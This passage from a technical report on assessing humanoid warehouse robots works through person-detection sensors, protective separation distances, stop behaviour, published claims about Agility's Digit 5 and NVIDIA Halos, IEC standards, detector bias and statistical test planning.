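The experiments give the bound limited support. CORE succeeded in 28 of 30 unsafe simulated trials (93.3%), but these were only six tasks, each run five times. On a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot robot, it succeeded in 13 of 15 trials (86.6%). That is below 90%, but two failures in 15 trials are too few to contradict the guarantee. In one failed simulation, the model listed a table and a bin but missed a visible wet-floor sign. It identified the sign in the other four trials of that task, which suggests that its misses do not always persist, but five trials are too few to estimate how often they do.

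A 90% guarantee would be far too weak for the warehouse even if every assumption held. If the robot headed straight for a person in all 20 encounters an hour and entered the unsafe area in 10% of them, it would enter that area twice an hour. Some of these entries would only breach a safety margin around the person, but two entries an hour is still very far from one injury per million hours.

The method is still useful to an assessor because it requires the manufacturer to state the detection probability, the time per look, the distance available and the share of situations in which detection fails. In the warehouse, that share is at least 1% because the detector always misses kneeling workers. The total accepted risk δ therefore cannot fall below 1% per encounter, even if the robot walks more slowly or takes more looks.

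## Choosing sensors, safe distances and a safe response

The example warehouse robot must miss no more than one kneeling worker in 40,000, and a camera with one learned detector is unlikely to achieve that. The manufacturer therefore needs a safety channel, with sensors, a computer and stop logic that are separate from the software controlling how the robot carries boxes. The manufacturer has to decide what this channel detects, at what distance, and what the robot does next. These decisions affect each other because a slow response needs a long detection distance, which rules out some sensors.

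### What each sensor registers

| Sensor | What it registers | Where it fails | Performance level typically available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety laser scanner | Distance to the nearest surface in one flat plane | People above or below the plane; false stops in dust or fog | d |
| Safety-rated 3D camera | Surfaces inside a volume | Strong sunlight, very dark or shiny surfaces, long distances | c or d, depending on the model |
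| Safety radar | Reflections from objects, especially moving ones | People who keep very still, stray reflections from metal racks | Up to d |
| Learned camera detector | Image patterns that resemble people in its training data | Unfamiliar light, postures, clothing or surroundings | None by default; the manufacturer has to justify one |

These levels are typical of products on the market and apply only to the sensor. An assessor should read the certificate for the exact model and settings, because a longer range or a different mounting can invalidate it.

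Protecting the kneeling worker requires level e, and the scanner reaches only level d. Light curtains, which detect anything that breaks a row of beams, can reach level e, but they monitor an opening rather than the space beyond it. With a curtain at each end of the shared aisle, the robot would have to stop whenever anyone walked in. The manufacturer could instead combine two different kinds of sensor and show by calculation that together they reach level e, or change the robot or the work so that the hazard requires a lower level.

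A humanoid also tilts its scanner as it walks, unlike a level, rigid base. If the scanner is 0.3 m above the floor and the robot leans 5° forward, the beam hits the floor 3.4 m ahead and the robot stops unnecessarily. If the robot leans 5° back, the beam is 0.6 m high at the same distance and passes over someone lying in the aisle. Tests with the robot standing still would not reveal either error.

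### Stopping for any object

The stop logic behind a laser scanner checks only whether something is inside a set area. It does not label objects, so it cannot mistake a person for luggage. The robot stops for a kneeling cleaner or a man carrying a mattress on his head, as long as part of their body crosses the scanner's plane in that area.

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a common arrangement for robot arms, with a protective field inside a larger warning field. The robot stops if anything enters the protective field and runs at full speed if the warning field is clear. In between, its speed is the full speed multiplied by

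(d − d₀) / (d₁ − d₀),

where d is the distance to the nearest person, d₀ the edge of the protective field and d₁ the edge of the warning field. With edges at 2 m and 4 m, a robot that normally moves at 1 m/s would slow to 0.5 m/s for anything 3 m away.

The drawback is that the robot stops needlessly. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021) note in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* that a driverless truck passing a robot cell slows the robot just as a person would, and that monitored areas often extend into walkways. In the warehouse, 20 people approach the robot each hour. If each causes a 15-second stop, the robot loses five minutes an hour. If 20 trolleys also pass each hour and cause stops of the same length, it loses ten.

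Safety zones that adjust to a robot's speed reduce lost production time but do not eliminate it. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) put a sphere around each link of a factory robot and recalculated the spheres' sizes every tenth of a second, enlarging them as the robot sped up. Total production time was still 11% longer than without safety interventions. A humanoid that has to regain its balance after each stop could lose more time.

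Himmelsbach and colleagues propose a smaller protective distance for objects than for people, since hitting an object costs only money. They tested thermal cameras, which detected a person up to 4 m away, although clothing hides much of the body's heat. They also considered pressure-sensitive floors, but the loads from people and vehicles overlap, because a worker carrying a load can put 60 kg on one foot, while a driverless truck may put only 50 kg on a wheel.

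The proposal would recover some working time, but the safety function would again depend on identifying objects correctly. If the system mistakes a worker in a thick hooded jacket for a machine, the robot comes too close to him. A safer version would treat everything as a person unless a truck transmits its position and that position matches the sensor reading. Even then, the system would have to check that nobody is walking beside the truck.

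Stopping for any object also prevents some of the work. To take a box from a rack, the robot has to approach the rack, which the scanner detects as an obstacle. The usual solution is to shrink or switch off part of the scanner's field there. A worker might be kneeling at a low shelf in the same place, so the assessor should ask what protects her while the field is reduced.

To hand a box to a person, the robot also has to come within reach, where it must limit its speed and the force of any contact. The existing force limits come from studies of what the human body can tolerate, but they were written for robot arms and may not suit a whole humanoid. Sensing skin is little help at normal speed. Himmelsbach and colleagues cite a capacitive skin that detects an obstacle from only 2 to 5 cm away. With a 0.2-second reaction time and half a second of even braking, an arm could stop within 5 cm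 only if it was moving at 0.11 m/s or less and the person kept still.

### Calculating the protective separation distance

The protective separation distance is the smallest gap that still lets the robot reach a safe state before contact. Its formula first appeared in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work near people. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), ISO 10218:2025 now includes it in Annex L, which is mandatory for those who claim to follow the standard. The distance is

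S = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z_d + Z_r.

In this illustrative example, the person walks at 1.6 m/s, the robot moves towards them at 1.0 m/s, the system reacts in 0.2 seconds, and the robot brakes at a constant rate over 0.5 seconds.

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sₕ | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.5) | 1.12 m |
| Sᵣ | How far the robot moves before braking starts | 1.0 × 0.2 | 0.20 m |
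| Sₛ | How far the robot moves while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.5 | 0.25 m |
| C | How far a hand or foot can enter the field before the sensor registers it | Allowance | 0.20 m |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | Allowance | 0.15 m |
| Z_r | Error in the robot's own position | Allowance | 0.05 m |
| S | Protective separation distance | Sum | 1.97 m |

The person's own movement accounts for more than half of the total. Slowing the robot therefore reduces the total less than one might expect, while any added delay increases it substantially.

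| Change to the example | Distance |
|---|---|
| None | 1.97 m |
| Robot at 0.5 m/s, with the same reaction and braking times | 1.75 m |
| Warehouse speeds: person 2.0 m/s, robot 0.8 m/s | 2.16 m |
| Another 0.5 s to confirm a detection | 3.27 m |
| A 2 s controlled descent in place of the 0.5 s stop | 5.12 m |
| Both the longer confirmation and the descent | 6.42 m |

A manufacturer may add a confirmation delay to reduce false alarms, for example by requiring a detection in five successive frames at ten frames a second. During that half-second, the person and the robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 m/s, which adds 1.3 m to the safe distance. If the manufacturer calculated that distance using a single frame but the robot waits for five, the robot will stop too late.

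*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that these times have to account for the software's worst-case running time and the hardware's behaviour during a fault. An average processing time is therefore not enough. The framework leaves out the stopping distance Sₛ because it aims to slow the robot without ever stopping it. A humanoid will sometimes need to stop, so a manufacturer who adopts this method has to add Sₛ back.

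The controlled descent adds far more distance. The person can walk 3.52 m in the 2.2 seconds before the robot is down, and the robot covers 0.2 m while reacting and another 1.0 m if it slows evenly throughout the descent. With the 0.4 m of allowances, the total is 5.12 m. If the robot stopped walking in half a second and then lowered itself on the spot for another 1.5 seconds, it would need 4.37 m. Even a robot already standing still would have to start its descent when the person was 3.92 m away.

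In the warehouse, a worker may step out from between two racks 2 m ahead of the robot. At the illustrative speeds, a half-second stop would be just in time, but a two-second descent to a kneeling position would be too late, however slowly the robot was walking. The thermal cameras that Himmelsbach and colleagues tested would also have too short a range for the 5.12 m case. A manufacturer that relies on kneeling needs either sensors with a longer range or a faster first response.

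The allowances also need checking. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* ignores the robot's position error because this error is typically about 0.1 mm for an arm. A walking humanoid sways and its feet can slip, so its manufacturer has to measure the error. The error in the person's position can be even larger. In Taiwo and Ekechi's tests, position estimates from a single camera were typically off by more than half a metre even with the better method, which is more than all three allowances combined.

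The formula assumes the sensor detects the person, so a longer distance does not protect a kneeling worker the detector misses in every frame.

### Why cutting power is unsafe

There are three categories of stop in machine safety. A category 0 stop cuts power immediately. A category 1 stop cuts it only after the machine has stopped, and a category 2 stop leaves it on even then. Ding and colleagues, who work at Siemens, compare stopping a walking robot with a conventional emergency stop in which two switches cut the power. Engineers can calculate a performance level for those switches from their wear and test data, but not for a walking robot, because its safe state depends on balance software that has no such level.

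The robot may also receive the stop command with one foot in the air, and it must put that foot down before it can stand still. At the speeds in the worked example, every extra tenth of a second of stopping time can add as much as 0.26 m to the separation distance. The assessor should therefore use the longest stop found at any point in the stride, with the heaviest permitted load and a worn robot, rather than a stop from a standing pose.

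The third-generation Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot made by the US company Agility Robotics, at first had only a remote emergency stop, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell if it lost contact with that controller. The company later moved a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop for emergencies and lost communication.

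heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that Digit's motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* adds that the power then goes off and that the safety controller's functions meet performance level d. For the final step to be safe, Digit must have reached a pose that it can hold without power. An assessor should ask to see that pose, with and without a load.

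*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) collected 126 hazardous events involving humanoids and people. In 18, the robot fell onto a person; in 13, it made a wrong movement after a perception error; and in six, the hazard came from stopping or restarting. The events came from 48 research papers, 15 demonstration reports and 63 online videos, not from accident records, so the shares do not indicate how often each type occurs at work. The events still support testing the stop itself as a hazard.

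Wen also found that 73% of the accidents involved at least two warning signs, such as a slipping foot and a twisting torso, within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, so a two-second descent could take longer than the whole sequence.

### Stopping upright, stepping away and kneeling

| Response | Main advantage | Main weakness | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop upright | Usually the quickest | Needs power and balance for as long as the person is near | A stop in mid-step, then a push, with the heaviest load |
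| Step away | Increases the gap and may let work continue | The robot may step onto someone it has not detected | People behind and beside the robot, and a blocked escape route |
| Kneel or sit | Lowers the body and can end in a pose that needs no power | Takes longer, and the knees, torso or load may hit someone on the way down | A person close by at each stage of the descent |

Stopping upright suits a brief encounter, such as a worker crossing the aisle several metres ahead. It protects people less well when they stay beside the robot, which could still lose its balance after stopping and injure them. A robot 1.8 m tall can reach nearly 1.8 m when it falls. Adding that reach to the 1.97 m in the example gives almost 3.8 m, so 1.97 m is enough only if the robot reliably stays on its feet.

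Stepping away requires better perception than stopping does. The robot has to detect the person ahead and confirm that the space it is moving into is empty. That space is often behind the robot, where its cameras may not be pointing. In a narrow aisle, there may be no free space. The manufacturer should therefore treat stepping away as an addition to stopping, and make sure the robot can still stop when its route is blocked.

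Kneeling is most useful before someone arrives to work near the robot for a while. If a person is already within arm's reach, kneeling may be the most dangerous thing the robot can do, and standing still could be better. In a graded response, the robot could slow down first, stop at the protective distance, and kneel only if enough clear space remains. The safety channel would then have to measure that space reliably, because the wrong response could injure someone.

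### What Agility has published about Digit 5

Agility unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), earlier models had to work behind barriers, but the company designed this one to work near people without them. The commercial reason is floor space. Agility's chief business officer said that a warehouse could not surround each of 150 robots with plexiglass walls.

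According to the company's announcement, as reported by the Australian technology site techAU, Digit uses several sensors and learned software to monitor for people. It can move around a person, stop or sit down, and it signals its movements with lights and sounds. A separate safety controller triggers the response if someone comes too close. The robot weighs 129 kg and can carry 22.7 kg, so about 150 kg would come down if it fell with a full load.

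The descriptions don't make clear how independent the safety controller is. Claims Journal calls it a software-based control mechanism, while techAU calls it a separate controller. Both could be accurate, because a separate controller also runs software. The assessor needs to know whether the controller has its own sensors, power supply and connection to the motors. If it receives only a "person present" signal from the learned detector, it will not respond to anyone the detector misses.

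The graded response also depends on the detector's output. Agility's chief technology officer said that Digit chooses its response according to the kind of human presence it detects (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). This could make Digit more productive than a robot that always stops, but a wrong position or label could make it walk around someone when it should have stopped.

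| Claim | Published evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Digit 5 sits when someone comes near | Tangermann describes a promotional video in which it kneels as a person turns a corner | How often it fails, how long it takes and how close the person may be |
| Digit has a record of commercial use | Claims Journal reports over 65,000 hours at customers' sites | How many of those hours involved people inside the protective distance |
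| Digit's safety controller meets level d | Automation World reports this for an earlier model | The level of Digit 5's whole function, from sensor to stable pose |
| Digit 5 can share a floor with people | Agility's design description | Independent results from a workplace without barriers |

The 65,000 hours are useful evidence about wear and falls, but they provide little about person detection because the barriers kept most people away. Even if all those hours had been in open aisles, they would fall far short of the at least one million hours per dangerous failure that level d requires.

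Claims that the problem is solved go further than the published results. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, an interviewee from a robot company says that a humanoid must recognise an approaching person as a human and "not a stone pillar", then respond safely, and that the company has solved this problem. The interview includes no miss rate to support the claim. In its own account, Agility is more cautious about future markets and accepts that robots serving the public will need better technology and stronger evidence.

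The published accounts of Digit 5 do not give the rate of missed detections, per frame or per encounter, or the rate of false alarms. They also omit detection results by posture, clothing and lighting, the distance at which the robot detects people, and the time it takes to stop or sit. They mention vision-based sensors without naming the types or showing the coverage behind the robot. An assessor needs several of these figures to calculate the protective separation distance, and should request them before accepting a trial without barriers. Agility expects to offer early access in the first half of 2027, so there is time to obtain them.

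### What NVIDIA's Halos adds

NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics on 22 June, with Agility as its first user. Halos combines hardware, an operating system and example safety applications that robot manufacturers can build into their own designs. Agility's Digit robot uses two parts of Halos to detect people, the IGX Thor computer and a software layer called Halos Core. The announcement does not list NVIDIA's system of external cameras among Digit's components.

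According to a technical post by NVIDIA, IGX Thor has a section called the safety island, with its own power, clocks and connections, that is physically isolated from the main processors. NVIDIA describes it as capable of safety integrity level 3, roughly equivalent to performance level e. The isolation could keep a crash in the learned software from disabling the stop logic, but a stop program on the island would still receive no warning about a kneeling worker whom the detector had missed. NVIDIA has published no miss rate for people, and independent inspection of the components was still under way in June.

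The external cameras are part of a separate design, which NVIDIA calls "outside-in" safety because the cameras watch the robot's surroundings from around the worksite instead of from the robot. The software works in four steps.

1. The camera software tracks people and vehicles and reports events, such as a worker entering a loading area.
2. A monitor looks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike the training data.
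3. Another program combines events from several cameras, forwards those with high confidence and discards those that arrive late.
4. A decision program on the safety island can stop the robot, change its speed or temporarily switch off its onboard protection.

NVIDIA's example is a driverless forklift loading a trailer. Its onboard sensors misidentify the cargo and trailer walls as obstacles in its path, so it crawls or stops. When the cameras show the forklift inside the trailer and nobody in the loading area, the system switches off the onboard protection. The system switches the protection back on if a worker enters or the images become unreliable.

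This saves time, but it makes a missed detection more dangerous. With the onboard protection off, neither system protects a worker whom the cameras miss. The image monitor would help if steam covered a lens or a lamp went out, but not if the images were clear and the detector failed to recognise the worker's posture. Uber's test car in Tempe had a similar weakness, because its self-driving system disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever it was in control.

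NVIDIA requires high confidence before the system forwards an event. This makes sense for a report that the loading area is empty, but it could delay or block a warning that someone has entered. Discarding late events could have the same effect. Manufacturers can change these settings. An assessor should check that the onboard protection stays on when a report is uncertain or late, and should test the system with a person whom it detects only at low confidence.

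External cameras would be more useful to the warehouse humanoid as an additional trigger for stopping. They could detect a worker around a corner or behind the box in the robot's arms early enough for a slow descent. If the cameras could only add stops and not switch off the onboard sensors, the robot would be no less safe when they missed someone than it would be without them. They would still need testing from their actual mounting positions, because a steep downward view can make people much harder to detect.

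FORT Robotics (2026), a maker of safety controls, announced an application based on the same design. It calls the result "safety-certifiable", which means only that it could be certified. Its examples of cost savings include trailer unloading and restocking with existing building cameras. Cameras installed for security may have blind spots or delays that matter little to a guard but would be dangerous in a stop function.

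### Siemens' approach with a light curtain

Ding and colleagues at Siemens, which makes industrial controls, have published a more detailed safety design for a Unitree G1 humanoid than Agility has for Digit 5. The G1 picks up small cubes and puts them down in a cell of about 3 m by 1.5 m. A conveyor blocks most of the perimeter, and a light curtain guards the open side.

If a person crosses the curtain or presses the emergency stop, a safety controller sends a stop command by radio. Software on the robot then uses the balance software to halt the robot in a standing pose. The robot must also stand still if the radio link fails, unlike the earlier Digit that fell when it lost contact. Nobody can restart the task until an operator clears the cause and confirms a manual reset.

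The detection and decision parts are well understood. In a similar Siemens reference design, they have a combined rate of about 6 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures an hour, well within the limit for level e. Ding and colleagues do not claim this rating for the whole G1 cell, because the robot's own computer and balance software have no such rating. They tentatively compare the standing halt with a category 1 stop, but category 2 seems closer because the power stays on to hold the pose.

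The robot also has a lidar that stops it near obstacles, but the researchers leave this out of the safety argument because they have not established its reliability or independence. Agility could make its own safety argument easier to assess by likewise stating which responses count towards safety and which only help the robot work smoothly.

| Question | Digit 5 | Siemens cell with the G1 |
|---|---|---|
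| Where may people be? | On the same floor, if the design proves safe | Outside the curtain while the robot works |
| What detects them? | Vision-based sensors and learned software | Beams across the open side |
| Can misidentification affect the response? | Yes | No, because any interruption triggers a stop |
| What happens next? | The robot moves around them, stops or sits | The robot stands still and keeps balancing |
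| What evidence is missing? | Detection rates, distances and response times | A performance level for the robot's own stop |

The Siemens design avoids the detector's weaknesses by keeping people away from the robot, so it does not solve the problem of the shared aisle. With the values in the worked example, a robot walking towards the curtain would also have to be at least 1.97 m from it when someone entered, which is most of the cell's length. The curtain would have to be further out, or the robot would have to stop faster or stay at the far end of the cell.

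A light curtain detects when someone crosses it, but not whether that person is still inside the cell. Someone who has passed through could be crouching beside the conveyor when a colleague presses reset. The operator therefore needs a clear view of the whole cell from the reset control, or the cell needs another sensor that detects people inside it.

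## Testing person detection across people and conditions

Unlike a safety laser scanner, a learned person detector usually comes without a certificate based on standard tests, so the robot's manufacturer has to design the tests.

### What the sensor standards require

IEC publishes two families of standards for sensors that protect people. IEC 61496 covers particular technologies, such as laser scanners. IEC TS 62998 is more general and, according to IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2019), applies only where the standard for a particular type of sensor is missing or incomplete.

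For laser scanners, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025) defines detection capability as the ability to detect specified test pieces in a specified zone. If the scanner monitors a flat plane, the test piece is a cylinder with the diameter of the smallest object the supplier claims the scanner can detect. The standard covers sizes from 30 to 200 mm. Further tests check whether lamps, bright backgrounds or stray reflections interfere with detection.

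This method suits a scanner because a few difficult tests support a claim about many easier cases. The scanner sends out infrared light and measures what comes back, so its response depends mainly on an object's size, reflectivity and distance. A scanner that detects a thin, dark cylinder should also detect a thicker or brighter leg in the same place.

Targets have no such order from easy to hard for a learned person detector. The detector should ignore a plain cylinder, so a standing mannequin would be a better test piece, but a detector that finds a standing figure 6 m away may still miss a kneeling one at 2 m. The IEC scanner standard excludes complex classification of objects and outdoor use.

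IEC's specification for stereo cameras, *Safety of machinery* (2022), uses black, grey, white and retroreflective test pieces. It excludes complex classification and does not consider moving cameras. A humanoid's head camera moves with every step, so a certificate under this specification would not be enough. IEC refers manufacturers to IEC TS 62998-1 for anything the specification leaves out.

IEC's draft *Varnost strojev* (2026), cited here by its Slovenian title, would turn IEC TS 62998-1 into a full standard. According to the draft, IEC 61496 covers typical indoor industrial conditions and objects that represent parts of adults' bodies. Functional safety standards such as ISO 13849, it says, give too little guidance on making sure that a sensor can detect the specified object in difficult surroundings. The draft would require the manufacturer to specify what the sensor must detect and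 in which conditions, and then verify by analysis and testing that it can. In a public place, a sensor may have to detect wheelchairs, walking sticks and infusion stands as well as people, and an annex gives children's body sizes. National committees had until 1 May 2026 to vote, and the text can still change.

IEC TS 62998 also grades sensors into performance classes A to E. *Ensuring the Safe Detection of Persons w/ 2D Lidar* (Nehrkorn and Glieden, 2019), a presentation from the sensor maker SICK, matches these classes to performance levels a to e. Its example for class B assumes that the sensor has to respond once an hour. Fewer than one position measurement in 100,000 may then fall outside the stated margin of error. If each such error led to a missed stop, the rate would be 10⁻⁵ an hour, the upper limit for level b. The warehouse robot meets people 20 times an hour, so the same sensor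 would cause 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed stops an hour, which is above the upper limit even for level a. An assessor should check how many responses an hour the supplier assumed.

The most relevant part for learned detectors is IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), which covers sensor technologies and algorithms. It treats algorithms built from training data separately from those that engineers write to a specification. If a sensor moves, the manufacturer has to consider its speed and how the movement changes an object's appearance. The document gives guidance and does not require a particular design.

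A companion report, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2020), works through an example of a 30 kg robot that carries mail across a university campus in daylight. The people around it include wheelchair users and children. The example assumes that children aged four to ten have an adult with them, and that nobody approaches the robot faster than 0.8 m/s because signs and other measures tell people not to run. IEC warns that the example is only an illustration. Copying the assumed speed would be unwise, because a child who runs at 3 m/s despite the signs covers 2.1 m in 0.7 seconds, while a person walking at 0.8 m/s covers 0.56 m. A test plan for such a robot should include a dummy that represents a running child.

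### Which people detectors miss

The standards leave manufacturers to decide which people to include in their tests, and published studies can help them choose. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from vehicle-mounted cameras. Two annotators labelled each pedestrian as male or female and as a child or an adult, and one of the four image sets already had labels for skin tone. The miss rates below are averages over the eight detectors.

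| Groups compared | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children / adults | 43.9% / 23.8% | 41.3% / 18.8% | 63.2% / 37.7% |
| Women / men | 21.5% / 20.3% | 17.3% / 17.2% | 36.6% / 33.2% |
| Dark skin / light skin | 29.7% / 30.2% | 27.2% / 27.3% | 44.0% / 47.2% |

Age made by far the largest difference. All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults, and the gap was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image set. The night figure for children is less certain, because the published percentages imply that only 71 children appeared in the night images.

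Li and colleagues found no significant difference in how often detectors missed women and men, either overall or by day. At night, all eight detectors missed women more often, six of them significantly. The average difference by skin tone was not significant, by day or at night. Three of the four general-purpose detectors missed people with light skin significantly more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 percentage points. These results give no reason to expect a person detector to miss people with dark skin more often, but the manufacturer still has to check its own detector.

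Detectors with better average performance still missed children more often than adults. The two that missed the fewest adults missed about 5% of adults and about 26% of children. The detector with the most misses overall missed 45% of adults and 61% of children. A manufacturer that reports only an average could therefore improve its figure while children remain at much greater risk than adults.

Children's smaller size in the image may explain part of the gap, since the people the detectors missed also tended to appear small. A manufacturer can check this by comparing miss rates for children and adults who appear at the same height in pixels. If the gap remains, the cause may be a lack of children in the training data. The gap could be smaller for a humanoid, because a child 2 m away fills much more of the image than one across a street. But the humanoid's steep downward view could make the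 gap larger.

Li and colleagues included only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them, and did not label wheelchair users or crouching people. The warehouse robot will meet harder cases, including people whose hips, knees and ankles are hidden behind a pallet or a low shelf. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, the miss rate rose most when these joints were hidden. The declared conditions for the warehouse include all adult staff, so the manufacturer also has to test the detector with wheelchair users, even if none work there yet.

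### The reflective clothing test

Warehouse workers often wear reflective clothing so that drivers notice them. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) tested whether this clothing also helps automatic braking. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (IIHS, 2025) describes how researchers drove three 2023 car models at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy crossing their path in the dark, varying the dummy's clothing and the lighting at the crossing. The table shows how much two of the cars slowed on average with low-beam headlights.

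| Clothing | Honda CR-V: no light / 10 lux / 20 lux | Mazda CX-5: no light / 10 lux / 20 lux |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% / 9% / 39% | 30% / 31% / 84% |
| White | 0% / 95% / 62% | 38% / 33% / 32% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% / 0% / 0% | 53% / 58% / 62% |
| Black with reflective strips on limbs and joints | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% / 0% |

The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the Mazda in 88%. Neither car slowed when the dummy wore reflective strips, whose movement helps human drivers recognise a person. The third car, a Subaru Forester, avoided the dummy in all but one run, so the problem is not inherent in automatic braking.

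The Honda had earned the second-highest grade in an earlier IIHS night test, in which the dummies wore black shirts and blue trousers. It did not perform as well when the dummies wore other clothes. A robot manufacturer that tests with only one set of overalls could likewise miss failures that occur with other clothing.

The effect of clothing also depended on the light. In the dark, the Mazda slowed more for the reflective jacket than for black clothing, but under 20 lux it slowed less for the jacket. Testing all four outfits only in the dark would have suggested that the jacket always helps. This is strong evidence for varying conditions in pairs.

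The results are for whole braking systems, so they do not show whether the cars failed to detect the dummy or detected it and did not brake. IIHS does not know why the strips caused problems. The warehouse is brighter, at 100 lux or more, and the robot has no headlights. But some depth cameras project their own infrared light, which reflective strips send straight back. The manufacturer should test the clothes that staff wear, with every sensor switched on.

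### A test plan for the warehouse robot

The plan starts from the declared operating conditions. To keep the example short, it uses four postures (walking, crouching, kneeling and lying), four degrees of obstruction, three kinds of light and three kinds of clothing. The robot walks at 0.8 m/s carrying its largest permitted box, because walking makes its view less steady and the box makes it less clear.

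The team begins with an easy scene in which a worker in a high-visibility vest walks in full view under full lighting. It then changes one condition at a time across ten more scenes. If the robot fails to detect the worker only when the worker kneels, the team knows that posture is the cause.

Sixteen scenes are enough to include every pair of conditions at least once, while testing all 144 combinations would take much longer. Each cell below is one scene.

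| Posture | Fully visible | A quarter hidden | Half hidden | Three quarters hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Full light, vest | Low sun, dark clothes | Half light, dark clothes | Half light, hooded jacket |
| Crouching | Low sun, hooded jacket | Full light, dark clothes | Half light, dark clothes | Half light, vest |
| Kneeling | Half light, dark clothes | Half light, vest | Full light, hooded jacket | Low sun, dark clothes |
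| Lying | Half light, dark clothes | Half light, hooded jacket | Low sun, vest | Full light, dark clothes |

The grid uses dark clothes and half light more often because they are probably the hardest conditions. It does not cover every combination of three conditions. For example, nobody crouches in a hooded jacket in half light. The team should add any missing combination that its search for triggering conditions has identified, as well as people who approach from the side or from behind.

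Real people should take part in the tests wherever the team can protect them, for example by holding the robot in an overhead frame or putting a barrier between it and the people. They should vary in height, build, age and skin tone, and include wheelchair users. None of them should appear in the training data. Dummies can take the dangerous roles, such as someone lying in the robot's path. A dummy may be easier or harder to detect than a person, so the team should first put people and dummies in the same safe scenes and compare the results.

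| What to record | How to measure it in the warehouse |
|---|---|
| Misses per encounter | Count every encounter in which the stop logic accepts no detection before the gap shrinks to 2.16 m |
| Detection distance | Measure the gap when the stop logic first accepts a detection |
| Delay | Measure the time from when the person comes into view to the stop command |
| False stops | Count stops with nobody there, at the same threshold |

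At the warehouse speeds, the protective separation distance is 2.16 m, so detecting a person at 1.9 m counts as a miss. A worker who steps out from between two racks 2 m ahead is already within that distance, so no detector could pass that test. The robot would have to slow down near such gaps, and the test would show whether the delay is short enough at the lower speed.

The team needs a separate measuring system, such as tracking cameras on the walls, because the robot's own distance estimate may be wrong. The team should report the longest delays and shortest detection distances as well as the averages. The records should also include the software version, the threshold and any detections that scored below it.

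### How many trials are enough

Suppose the detector misses nobody in n independent trials. Its true miss rate p could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.1%, the team needs about 3,000 trials without a miss for each condition the claim covers. With one miss, it needs about 4,750 trials, and with two, about 6,300. The team has to fix the number of trials in advance, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if the team keeps adding trials until the result looks good enough.

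At two minutes a trial, 3,000 trials take 100 hours. Running that many for all 16 scenes would take 1,600 hours, so the team could start with 60 trials per scene. These short tests can find serious weaknesses. If the detector misses 10% of people in a scene, 60 trials would almost certainly include at least one miss. If it misses 1%, the chance of seeing a miss is only 45%, so a test with no misses would not show that the scene is safe.

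Testing the camera alone against the limit for kneeling workers, one miss in 40,000, would take 120,000 trials, or 4,000 hours. Adding a separate safety channel with its own scanner reduces the number of trials. If tests show that the camera misses at most one kneeling worker in 1,000 and the scanner at most one in 40, both would miss the same worker at most once in 40,000, provided that their misses are independent. Those tests take about 3,000 trials of the camera and 120 of the scanner. But a rack that hides a worker from the camera may also hide her from the scanner. The team has to look for such shared causes and test both sensors together in those scenes, because multiplying the two rates would underestimate how often both miss.

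The rule also requires the trials to be independent of one another. Three thousand frames of one kneeling worker still count as only one encounter. Repeated walks by the same person are not fully independent either, because her height, build and way of moving stay the same. Statisticians describe this similarity with a correlation ρ between 0 and 1. If each person makes m walks, n walks are worth only

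n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. The table shows the approximate upper bound after 3,000 walks without a miss.

| People and walks | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 people, 1 walk each | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 300 people, 10 walks each | 0.1% | 0.55% | 1% |
| 30 people, 100 walks each | 0.1% | 5% | 10% |

If there are no misses, ρ cannot be estimated from the data, so the cautious choice is to count people instead of walks. Changing a person's clothes, position and direction between walks makes the walks less alike, but the manufacturer should still state how many people took part. Li and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times and averaged the results. Running the same software on the same recordings again can smooth out random variation in the software, but it does not add any pedestrians.

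Testers should calculate a separate upper bound on the miss rate for each small group. If 60 of the 3,000 trials involve wheelchair users and the detector misses none of them, the true miss rate for wheelchair users could still be as high as 5%. Reporting "no difference" between wheelchair users and others would be correct but would provide very little evidence about wheelchair users' safety.

If the team retrains the detector after a miss, it can't count the earlier trials, because they tested a different detector. Scenes from those trials may also now be in the training data, so the team needs new trials with new people.

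### What simulation and generated images add

In simulation, the team can place thousands of virtual people in front of the robot, including a child under its feet, without endangering anyone. The team also knows exactly where each virtual person is. Simulation is therefore a good way to search the 144 combinations for weaknesses and choose which combinations to test in the warehouse.

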